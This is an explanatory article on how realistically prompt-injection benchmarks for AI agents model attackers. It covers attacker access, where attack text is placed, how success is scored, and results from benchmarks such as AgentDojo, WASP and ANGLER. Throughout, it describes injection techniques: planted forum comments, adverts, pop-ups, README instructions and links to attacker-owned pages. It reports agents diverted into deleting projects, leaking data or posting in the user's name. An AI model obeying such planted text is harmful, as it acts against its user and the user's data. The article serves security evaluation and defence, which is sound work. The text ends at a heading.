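# Ecological validity in adversarial tests of AI agents: when an attack test resembles real use and when it does not

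## What does ecological validity mean for an attack test on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write to, and an attacker can plant instructions there in the hope that an agent will follow them. Developers measure this risk by staging attacks and counting how many succeed. Ecological validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test's conditions resemble those of real use in the respects that affect its result. A test that lacks it can overstate the danger if it gives the attacker abilities that no stranger has, or understate the danger if real attackers try harder or use more varied methods than the people who built the test.

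### How an attack reaches an agent

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a long forum page. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which such an agent works. At each step, the model either finishes and reports to the user or calls a tool, for example to open a page, read it or fill in a form. The browser carries out the call, and the software adds the result to the model's input for the next step. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes such a run as a sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. To summarise the forum page, the agent only has to open it, receive its text and write the summary. A harder task can take hundreds of tool calls, any of which may bring in text from a stranger.

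The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as text in one input. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Suppose a comment far down the forum thread tells any AI system reading the page to drop the summary and open the user's mailbox. A person would skip past the comment, but to the model it is a command in the same input as the user's request. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text that comes from tools, but this only creates a tendency, which a well-written comment may overcome.

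In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate user's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to a system could steer it by placing text where the system was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The comparison is stronger for agents with credentials, since an injection can then cause them to disclose data or make an unauthorised change, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes.

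Whether a sentence is an attack depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should treat that line as content and not act on it, but for an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. A test therefore has to specify the user's task and the system's rules before any result can count as a successful attack.

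### How a staged attack becomes a score

Red-teaming means playing the attacker to find failures. The attackers may be staff, programs or members of the public. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest, *LLMail-Inject*, in which 839 participants wrote emails to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message its user had not requested.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack trials that meet the test's definition of success. They pair it with utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that refused every request would have a perfect security score but be useless.

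AgentDojo, which Debenedetti's team released in 2024, became the standard test of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the test pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, which gives 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. A later version has 949 cases, according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). The attack text goes into a placeholder that the agent should read during the task, such as the body of an email. Code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attack achieved its goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

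AgentDojo reports utility without an attack, utility under attack, and a targeted attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also run each attacker goal as if the user had asked for it. This helps to distinguish an agent that resists the attack from one that could not have achieved the attacker's goal anyway. In 2024 the attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. For GPT-5, Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a rate of at most 0.2% on the existing agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% when they replayed attacks from their own contest.

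With a gap that wide, neither number on its own measures the risk to a user. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue that the ecological validity of tests such as AgentDojo has to be established rather than assumed. They add that a verified failure proves that an attack is possible but does not show how often it will happen.

### Where the term comes from

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how organisms infer the state of the world from uncertain cues. He coined "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, a narrower idea than lifelikeness. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates his scheme with an observer who judges another person's age. If the observer uses grey hair as a cue, its ecological validity is its correlation with age. How much the observer relies on it is a separate quantity, called cue utilisation.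 Applying Brunswik's measure literally to agents would mean treating a test score as the cue and measuring how well it correlates with the rate of compromise in real use. This would require incident rates for many deployed agents.

Another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, concerns how closely an experiment resembles real life. According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik complained that psychologists had a double standard, because they sampled people in order to generalise to a population but picked stimuli and tasks by hand. He wanted them to sample situations as well. In representative design, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) describe it in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, a researcher first specifies the conditions to which the findings should apply, and then how the experiment represents them.

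Later psychologists conflated the two ideas. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* quotes a textbook definition in which a study has high ecological validity if its conditions resemble the natural setting where people will apply the results.

Holleman and colleagues think this later sense is too vague to be useful. Researchers seldom define it, so one can dismiss an experiment as artificial while another accepts it. Holleman and colleagues cite a dispute from the end of the 19th century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning in cats by shutting them in puzzle boxes. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the set-up unnatural without identifying any specific way in which it was unsuitable. Holleman's team proposes that researchers stop referring to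 "the real world" and name the particular context they are interested in.

That advice suits agent testing well. "Realistic" is as vague a description of a benchmark as "natural" was of a cat box. A tester can compare a test with a more specific description, such as "an agent that summarises public forum pages for a user whose mailbox is open". Some AI researchers have moved in this direction. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) defines a real deployment distribution over situations and treats the choice of test situations as the bottleneck, which is close to Brunswik's sampling argument. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), writing mainly about agents that do security work, want benchmarks to resemble a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as the world does. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific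 Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates realism of content from realism of style, since an example can have either without the other. Someone still has to decide which resemblances matter, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls ecological validity a judgment rather than a computed statistic.

### Three neighbouring kinds of validity

A test can be flawed in ways that have little to do with how closely it resembles real use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes its definitions from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. These definitions concern trials with human participants, but they apply to agents with little adjustment.

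A test has internal validity if the thing the tester changed caused the difference in the result. For example, a developer might add a defence and find that the attack success rate halves. If the defence also uses up the agent's token budget (its allowance of text), more runs may stop before the agent reaches the planted comment, and the developer could mistake these early stops for resistance to the attack. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a restrictive token budget as a threat to internal validity in tests of capability.

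Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that help run computer networks, counts unsafe tool use. An agent would therefore pass if an attacker misled it into a false diagnosis but it used no dangerous tool.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds when people, settings, treatments or outcomes change. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a low attack success rate that did not hold when the attacks changed. The rate was below 5% on earlier benchmarks but 32% on the emails from the LLMail-Inject contest.

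Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns whether a finding holds in real use. A finding could hold across a dozen simulated mailboxes but not in a real one.

### A definition from browser security

Zhang and colleagues make ecological validity one of four design criteria for BrowseSafe-Bench, their collection of web pages with and without planted attacks. They use the term to mean alignment with a realistic threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Their attacker puts text on a web page, either as someone who owns or has taken over the site or as an ordinary user who can post a comment or product description. They contrast this with tests in which the attacker can see the user's prompts or write into the agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

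This requirement is sound, but it covers only the attacker. The realism of the page falls under a separate criterion, and the definition does not cover the user's task, the agent's tools and permissions, or what counts as harm. BrowseSafe-Bench itself scores detectors on whether they recognise a malicious page, so a test can meet the definition without an agent taking any action. This scoring is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it cannot show what an agent would have done with the pages a detector missed.

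### Five respects in which a test can resemble real use

A fuller account has to cover the attacker's access, where the attack text is placed, the agent and its software, the user's task, and the outcome counted. This list draws on Chang and colleagues, who classify an injection together with the user's task and the surrounding system, and on Palia and colleagues, who include permissions, workflow and consequences among the dimensions of realism.

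On the forum page, the attacker is a stranger who can write in one comment box but cannot rewrite the site or read the agent's standing instructions. Access also includes what the attacker knows. Participants in LLMail-Inject knew how the defences worked, which a diligent attacker might learn from public write-ups, but could not see the assistant's replies or the exact names of its tools.

For placement, Guo and colleagues distinguish the surface that carries the text, such as a web page, an email or a README file (the introductory document in a software project), from the text's position at the start, middle or end of that surface. Placement also includes how well the text fits its surroundings.

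A user runs the model together with filters, permissions and perhaps a request for confirmation before money moves. Access controls can make a model's mistake harmless, and a tool that the test left out can make it serious. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that security claims specify the versions of the model and its software, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary.

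The user's task determines what the agent opens and what an injection can exploit. Chang and colleagues describe an instruction in an invoice that takes effect only if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. That attack would fail every time in a test where users only ask for summaries.

Tests also differ in which outcomes they count as a successful attack. For WASP, a test for web agents, *Meta-SecAlign* reports one score for whether the injection diverts the agent at any point and another for whether the agent completes the attacker's task. In most scenarios, the contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also required the agent's visible reply to conceal the attack from the user. An attack that succeeds under the loosest of these rules can therefore fail under the strictest.

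Averaging the five into a realism score isn't sensible, since a test may match real use in four respects and be useless because of the fifth. Many differences probably change nothing, such as the forum's colour scheme when the agent reads only text.

### From a test score to harm per task

The relation between a score and the risk in use is easier to see as a chain of probabilities. For a single task,

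P(harm) = P(attack present) × P(read, given present) × P(diverted, given read) × P(goal achieved, given diverted).

"Present" means the planted text is somewhere in the material relevant to the task. "Read", which researchers also call delivery, means the text reaches the model's input. "Diverted" means the agent starts to follow the injected instruction, whether or not it finishes.

Take some invented figures. Attacks are present in 1% of tasks, the agent reads 80% of those, the text diverts it in 10% of the cases where it reads it, and 20% of diversions achieve the attacker's goal. Then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00016, or 1.6 harmful outcomes in 10,000 tasks. With the same agent and the same attacks, different measures would give very different numbers:

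| Measure | Links it covers | Result with the invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion rate, as in WASP's first score | read, diverted | 8% |
| Conditional attack success rate, as in Guo and colleagues | diverted, goal achieved | 2% |
| Targeted attack success rate, as in Debenedetti and colleagues | read, diverted, goal achieved | 1.6% |
| Harm per task in real use | all four | 0.016% |

The conditional rate counts only trials in which the agent read the injected text, so an agent that never saw the text is not counted as having resisted it. A typical attack success rate covers the last three links, and test designers often make the "read" link nearly certain by putting the text where the task will lead the agent. None of these scores covers the first link, the probability that an attack is present. Every attack trial contains an attack, so the test sets that probability to 1, and the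 real value has to come from evidence outside the test. If attacks were present in one task in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the harm per task would fall tenfold, but the test scores would not change.

Multiplying the links is valid only if each one applies to the same mix of tasks and attacks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the tasks in a test use forums and half use company files. Injections divert the agent 18% of the time on the forum tasks and 2% of the time on the company-file tasks, an average of 10%. If real attackers post only on forums, the correct value is 18%, and the estimated rate of harm rises from 1.6 to about 2.9 in 10,000 tasks.

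The same problem appears in data from the LLMail-Inject contest. Participants sent about 371,000 emails in its first phase. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 triggered the email tool, and 3,000 triggered it with the right recipient and content, under 1% of all emails sent. Contestants could retry freely, and two of the four levels guaranteed retrieval, so these rates do not describe an ordinary inbox.

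The steps of an attack in that contest also depended on one another. Of the emails that the defences caught, 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Multiplying the overall rates of evasion (about 50%) and tool use (about 11%) would predict that 5.6% of retrieved emails both evaded the defences and triggered the tool, but only 2% did. Emails that triggered the tool were more likely to be caught, so a test without the detector would count many attacks that a deployed system might have stopped.

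## Does the test give the attacker only the access a real attacker would have?

In LLMail-Inject, the attackers could only send emails, just like any stranger who knows the user's address. Realistic limits are harder to set for web pages, because several parties each control a different part of the same page. An instruction to open the user's mailbox could arrive in a comment, an advert or a pop-up window, but a person who can post the comment usually can't create the pop-up. A test that ignores these differences may measure an attack that nobody could carry out on that site.

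### Commenters, advertisers and page owners

The lowest level of access is an account on someone else's site. On a forum, or on a code-sharing site such as GitLab, anyone who signs up can choose a username and write posts, comments and issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). The site decides where this text appears and how it looks. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) count content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. This includes timestamps and issue counts, which a stranger can change but which could hardly carry an instruction. They accept including these because whether a stranger can change something has a definite answer, while how much an attacker could say with it is a matter of judgment.

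An attacker can pay for an advert or a product listing to place text on pages where they could not post. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Web* that an attacker could aim an advert at the customers of one bank. Sellers also have a motive to attack. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a seller whose planted text leads an agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product its user asked for. The agent only shops, which it is authorised to do, so a test that looks only for unauthorised actions would miss the attack.

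Many adverts load in a frame from a different site. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's security design for agents in Chrome keeps frames unrelated to the user's task out of the model's input. A test that writes the advert directly into the page would overstate what an advertiser can do in such a browser.

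Someone who owns a web page, or has broken into it, controls everything on it, including the layout, forms, pop-ups and any text that people can't see. That control doesn't extend beyond the site. For example, the owner of a recipe site can't read a visitor's email, but the visitor's agent may be able to.

Even if a test lets the attacker write only in a comment box, it can also give them information that no commenter would have, such as the user's task, the user's account name or how the agent responds.

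### WASP: an attacker with a comment box

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against an attacker who has only the access of someone commenting on a website. The agents work on running copies of GitLab and Reddit, filled with pages taken from the real sites. The attacker can open issues and write comments on GitLab, and write posts and comments on Reddit, but can't alter the layout, create pop-ups, edit other people's text or see inside the agent.

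Each of the 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, is a specific harm, such as deleting the user's project, making the attacker's account a co-owner of it, changing the user's email address or sending someone a phishing message. The team checked by hand that every goal was achievable on the site. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on an issue or upvoting a post, which makes 42 scenarios. They wrote each attack both as plain text and as a link whose address contained the instruction, which brings the total to 84 cases.

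A program checks for end-to-end success by inspecting the final state of the site, such as whether the project still exists. For diversion, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent left the user's task.

Evtimov and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, agent software and defence. The attacks diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of cases, and the agent completed the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both diversion and completion, even though OpenAI had trained it to give text from tools less authority than the user's request. GPT-4o, with a system prompt that warned it against instructions on web pages, had the lowest diversion rate.

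The preprint's abstract at first gave ranges of 16% to 86% for diversion and 0% to 17% for completed attacks. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Evtimov and colleagues kept only the upper figure for diversion and a statement that agents often struggle to finish the attacker's task. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites 16% to 86% as WASP's attack success rates without mentioning that they count diversion. The highest rate of completed attacks was about a fifth of the highest diversion rate.

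### Why so few attacks finished

The low completion rates mostly reflected the agents' limited ability rather than their security. Evtimov's team labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand and found that its first action after encountering the injection served the attacker in nearly half of the cases. After that, it often clicked on something irrelevant and sometimes returned to the user's task. With no attack present, the agents completed only 2% to 21% of the standard GitLab and Reddit tasks. An agent that fails most ordinary tasks will probably also struggle to create an access key for an attacker.

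Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence" and warned that attacks might become more effective as agents improved. Their figures give the warning some support. The more vulnerable o1 agent finished about a fifth of the attacks that diverted it, compared with about a twelfth for a GPT-4o agent that saw screenshots. The comparison is rough because the two agents used different software.

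These scores are out of date, and later ones are hard to compare with them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran WASP on GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini and measured how often each was diverted. The rates were 15% to 29% on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit, and every model's pooled rate was between 32% and 37%. The pooled rate for o1 is far below the 58% and 86% that Evtimov's team had measured in two set-ups, which suggests that much of the score depends on the software and prompts around the model.

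In November 2026, Chow and colleagues reported that WASP attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time against an agent that used only a browser and 16.2% of the time against one that could also call the sites' APIs. A few months earlier, Nikolić and colleagues had written that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models. They strengthened the attacks and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4, where 17% (±8 points) succeeded. The choice of models may explain the disagreement.

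Other benchmarks suggest that fixed attacks now succeed much less often. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that standard attack templates succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and that the high success rates in recent papers, 42% to 98%, were concentrated among retired models. Incompetence is unlikely to explain low scores in agents of this generation. They may have learned to resist these attacks, or the attacks may simply be old, and a low score on a fixed set of attacks is consistent with either explanation.

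### WASP by its own standard

Evtimov and colleagues designed WASP because they thought earlier tests gave the attacker too much access. Some of those tests let the attacker control the whole page. In that case, they argue, the attacker may have no reason to hijack the agent, because whoever controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor, human or agent. Other researchers drew pop-ups or coloured text over a page without explaining how an attacker could do that on a site run by someone honest.

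They also objected to tests that give the attacker a harmless goal. In some tests, the attack counts as a success if the agent prints a phrase announcing that the attacker has won. This is fair evidence that the agent can be diverted, because it followed an instruction it should have ignored. But it doesn't show that an attacker could get the same agent to delete a project, which takes several correct steps in a row.

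WASP falls short of this standard in one important respect. In the main results, the attack text names the user's task and presents the attacker's instruction as a necessary step towards it. A stranger writing a comment doesn't normally know what a passing agent has come to do. The team also tried a version without this knowledge, on two agents whose system prompts warned them about injections:

| Agent | Diverted, attacker knows the task | Diverted, attacker doesn't know | Completed, attacker knows the task | Completed, attacker doesn't know |
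|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 32.1% | 3.6% | 0% |

The attacker's knowledge of the task accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4o's diversions and a third of Claude's. The completion figures are each based on zero to three successes out of 84, which is too few to compare.

How unfair this is depends on how well an attacker can guess the user's task. Someone who sends an agent to a GitLab issue often wants it to read or answer the issue, so an attacker who assumes this will often be right. The task is harder to guess on a general forum page. The realistic figure for a commenter probably lies between the two columns, and closer to the higher one on pages with a single obvious use.

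WASP's attackers can also know who the user is. In one successful attack that Evtimov and colleagues describe, the link in the planted Reddit post leads to a named user's account settings. An attacker who plants a post for any agent to find would not know whose account the agent was using. It is more realistic to assume this knowledge on GitLab, where the owner of a public project is publicly visible, or in an attack on one known victim.

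In other ways WASP makes the attacker's job too hard. Nikolić and colleagues noticed that an agent could complete the user's task, commenting on an issue, without reading the description that contained the attack. They replaced it with a task that required reading the description, and they gave the planted issues less conspicuous titles. They then showed another model the target agent's reasoning and had it revise the attacks, which produced new text for three of the 12 GitLab goals. Someone who can only post comments can't see the reasoning of another person's agent, although a determined attacker could run the same agent themselves. The standard wording in the strengthened set still names the user's task, so the test still gives the attacker that information.

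### Attackers who own the page

Attackers own websites, and agents visit pages their users have never heard of. The best-known test with an attacker who owns the website is EIA (environmental injection attack), by Liao and colleagues. Seip and colleagues describe it as adding deceptive form elements that are invisible on the screen, and Evtimov and colleagues list it among the attacks that assume control of an entire site. *When Bots Take the Bait* reports private data leakage of up to 70% under EIA and a similar attack, WIPI.

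The checkout argument works well against a test in which the agent types a card number into a visible field, because a human customer would have typed the same number. It works less well if the field is invisible, because a person wouldn't see it to fill it in, but an agent that reads the page's code might, and could copy in details from the user's request that the visible form has no field for. The argument fails if the page gets the agent to open the user's mailbox, since no form on the attacker's site could collect the contents of a visitor's mailbox. Full page control is therefore a reasonable assumption when the attacker wants something the page couldn't take from a human visitor, but the agent adds little to the danger when the page could take it anyway.

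The remaining question is whether agents reach such pages. Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest site owner and defend this by noting that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They add that visiting an outright malicious site is unsafe anyway, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. Chow and colleagues also trust the site's operator, and Seip and colleagues have the user list trusted sites and email contacts in advance.

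All three teams are designing defences, and they have to trust something before they can guarantee anything. Their assumption determines which attacks the guarantee covers. It is weak evidence about where agents go, because by the same statistic half of all traffic is outside those domains, and an agent looking up an obscure question may follow links its user would never have chosen. The point about malicious sites is also only partly convincing. Browsers have long had protections that stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent logged in to both sites can carry the data across itself, and to the browser this looks like the user's own activity.

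If an agent is free to follow links, an attacker who can only post comments may be able to send it to a page they fully control. Shapira and colleagues built a city guide with a comment section, posted malicious comments as ordinary visitors, and asked four agents to do jobs such as summarising a page. One comment claimed that the page was out of date and linked to what it said was a newer version. OpenAI's Operator followed the link, which in this harmless demonstration led to the BBC's site. A real attacker would have linked to their own page and had full control of what the agent read there. A test that keeps the agent on one site can't detect this problem.

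The success rates in *Mind the Web* deserve less weight than the demonstration. Attacks on the agent software Browser Use succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, with 20 trials for each pairing of attack and model. But some of the harder attacks needed rewording before they worked, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. The researchers also ran the site, so no moderator would delete their comments. The results also depended on the user's instructions. Operator posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name after the user had asked it to handle the job "end-to-end". When the instructions left out that phrase, the team found it much harder to make Operator post anything without first asking for confirmation.

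Developers need evidence from the real web to know how often attackers own the pages they use. Until they have it, it is safer to report results separately for attackers who can only comment on a page and attackers who own it, because a single average would not show which type the agent can withstand.

### Page content, pop-ups, banners and adverts compared

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to giving the attacker only the access a real attacker would have. The benchmark ran eight models on nine imitation websites, including versions of Facebook, GitHub and Walmart. Its attack program, also called ANGLER, revises its attacks based on earlier results. The program can place an attack in ordinary page content such as a post or support message, in a pop-up that covers the page, in a banner that warns of a problem, or in an advert. It can also append the attack to the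 user's own request.

An attack on the page can first get the agent to click a link or button, then give it further instructions on the page that opens. Huang and colleagues record how often the agent clicks and how often the attacker's goal is met at the end of the run. They don't say who could plant each kind of attack on a real site, so the second column below is an inference from the levels of access described earlier.

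| Where the attack sits | Who could put it there | Clicked, all models | Succeeded, all models | Succeeded, GPT-4o | Succeeded, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Succeeded, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page content | Commenter | 25.8% | 15.9% | 38.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Pop-up | Page owner | 52.4% | 17.1% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Banner | Page owner | 47.0% | 17.8% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Advert | Advertiser | 34.6% | 13.9% | 29.3% | 0% | 0% |
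| User's own request | Nobody with access only to the page | – | 31.5% | 56.6% | 39.8% | 32.5% |

The last row has a large effect on the headline. Huang and colleagues give an average attack success rate of 20.4%, and 15.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but both figures include attacks written into the user's request. An attacker might get text there by persuading the user to paste it in, which is a different attack from planting it on a page. No kind of page attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 more than 2.3% of the time. Anyone who read 15.2% as the risk from hostile web pages would be too high by a factor of more than six. (For attacks in the user's request, the paper's text gives this model 32.9%, not the 39.8% in its table. The conclusion is the same either way.)

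Pop-ups attracted twice as many clicks as page content but succeeded only slightly more often overall. The comparison isn't controlled, because the program chose which kind of attack to use in much of the testing. Still, pop-ups did better than page content against seven of the eight models, with a large difference for Qwen3.7-Flash (18.6% against 6.3%). A developer who tested only with pop-ups would usually overestimate the danger from commenters, but could also underestimate it, as with GLM-4.6V-Flash, where pop-ups scored 8.4% and page content 15.4%.

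Even the page-content row gives the attacker more control than most commenters have. The program can change the colour and size of its text and can delay an attack by up to three of the agent's steps, and few comment sections allow either. A third of the attacker's goals involve only browsing or navigation, so the attack succeeds if the agent finishes on the page the attacker chose. Many of those successes would count as little harm by the standard that Evtimov and colleagues set.

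The newest models show the reverse of the pattern in WASP, where agents started on the attacker's goal but failed to complete it. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 78% of its ordinary tasks when there was no attack, so it was able to carry out many of the attacker's goals. It seldom started on them, clicking the planted link or button in at most 5.4% of runs for any kind of page attack. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, generated the attacks, and a stronger attacker might have got it to click more often.

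## How much does the location of the malicious text change the result?

In the ANGLER results, an attack in a pop-up could differ from one in page content in wording as well as location, because the attack program could change both. To measure the effect of location alone, a tester has to put the same text in different places and keep everything else fixed. Guo and colleagues did this in October 2026 with eight models and 36 surfaces.

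The three testbeds were built by extending or joining tasks from existing benchmarks. Each of the ten coding tasks combines two to five command-line jobs in one project, and the attack can be in the project's README, its TODO list or one of 17 code and data files. Each of the ten tool-use tasks combines six to eight AgentDojo tasks, with 13 places for the attack, such as restaurant reviews, calendar invitations, shared documents and the memo line of a bank transfer. The ten workflow tasks use four office applications, where the attack can be a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a Confluence wiki page or a ticket in the issue tracker Jira. There are 24 attacker goals in all, and the malicious text can go at the start, middle or end of the content in each place. Scripts checked whether each attack succeeded.

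### Separating delivery from compliance

Guo's team wanted to know how often agents obeyed attack text they had read. They ran each coding task three times without an attack and kept only the files that the agent opened in every run. Agents still vary from run to run, so the team also checked whether the exact attack text appeared in what the agent retrieved. They reported the conditional attack success rate, which counts only the trials in which the agent read the attack text.

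The ordinary attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent read the text, multiplied by the share of those trials in which it obeyed. An ordinary rate of 10% could mean that the agent read the text every time and obeyed it one time in ten, or that it read the text one time in ten and obeyed it every time it did. The rate is less stable in the second case, because a new system prompt telling the agent to check the file containing the text first could raise it to 100%. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) make the same split in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, calling the two shares reachability and compliance, and recommend that testers report both.

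Guo's team also sorted the tool-use attacks that agents read but did not complete by how the agents responded. GPT-4o ignored the text in 81.3% of these cases, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and explicitly rejected it in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and rejected it in 33.2%. An ignored attack is weaker evidence of security than a rejected one, because the agent may not have recognised the text as hostile and might follow it in a different file.

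### The trust region effect

On average, the GPT-5.4 agent followed the attack 2.6 times as often when the text was in the README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that agents behave as if some parts of their environment deserve more trust than others. They infer this trust from behaviour, since they did not examine the model's internal workings.

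The average hides large differences between attacker goals. These are the conditional rates for four of the seven coding goals:

| Where the text sat | List every file on the project | Add unsafe database code | Copy the system's account file | Write discriminatory selection code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
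| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

The other three goals, which include deleting the account file, succeeded at most 2% of the time in any location, so most of the effect comes from the first two. Both look like ordinary project chores, which may be why the agent accepted them from a README, where developers often put instructions for contributors. For the discriminatory code, the order of locations reversed, and code files were the most effective.

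Suppose two teams test this agent with the file-listing attack, and each will approve the agent if fewer than a quarter of attacks succeed. One team puts the malicious text in the README, counts 86 successes in 100 runs and rejects the agent. The other puts it in a code file, counts 19 and approves the agent. Both teams use the same model, text and attacker's goal, and they count only runs in which the agent read the text. Both measured correctly, but each judged the whole agent from one kind of file. With the discriminatory-code attack, the README team would have had the lower score.

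In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed attacks in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the group of attacker goals, and attacks in emails 19% to 36% of the time. Strangers can often write to all three, so a test that used only email would have understated what a stranger could do to this agent. GPT-5.4 followed attacks much less often in the workflow tasks. An attack that spread a phishing notice succeeded 23% of the time from GitHub comments, 17% from Slack, 9% from Confluence and never from Jira. With ten tasks and three positions, each of these figures probably rests on about 30 trials, so the ranking of locations with similar rates is uncertain.

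File format can also change the result. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid an instruction in question-and-answer material and checked whether the agent saved it to its long-term memory. The agent software OpenClaw saved it in 99.4% of trials with plain text, 67.2% with a PDF and 54.5% with an image. Claude Code showed the same order. They suggest that this is because plain text goes straight into the agent's input, while a PDF or image usually needs an extra tool call, after which the agent is more likely to treat the content as untrusted. A test that pastes text in directly could therefore overstate the risk from attachments.

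### Different models have different weak surfaces

Malicious text was also more effective in README and TODO files than in code and data files against Grok-4.6 and GPT-5-mini. In the tool-use tasks, though, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to malicious text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was more vulnerable to it in shared documents and calendar entries.

The models also differed greatly in how often they followed the attacks they read. Gemini-3.1-Pro followed 67.0% in the coding tasks and 65.3% in the workflow tasks, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed at most 2.6% in any testbed. With rates this low, moving the same text to different locations shows little about where these models are weakest. Different wording might show more, since an attack program that Guo's team trained succeeded in a third of its attempts against GPT-5.4, while their templates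 all failed.

The location of the attack text can also change which of two models looks safer. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo with the same attack text placed either in a tool's output, as in most tests, or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. GPT-4.1 followed the attack 54.9% of the time when it was in the output and 6.8% when it was in the description, while Gemini-3-Flash followed it 8.8% and 74.6% of the time. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that looked safer differed between the two locations.

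A stranger can put text into the output of a tool that reads reviews or email, but only someone who supplies or tampers with the tool can change its description. The 74.6% figure therefore matters most to users who install tools from strangers. Testing only outputs missed little for most models, since the median model's rate in the worse of the two locations was only 1.4 percentage points above its rate for outputs. But it most underestimated the rates of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the only two models below 10% on outputs, which both exceeded 10% on descriptions.

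### A trusted file that the agent seldom opens

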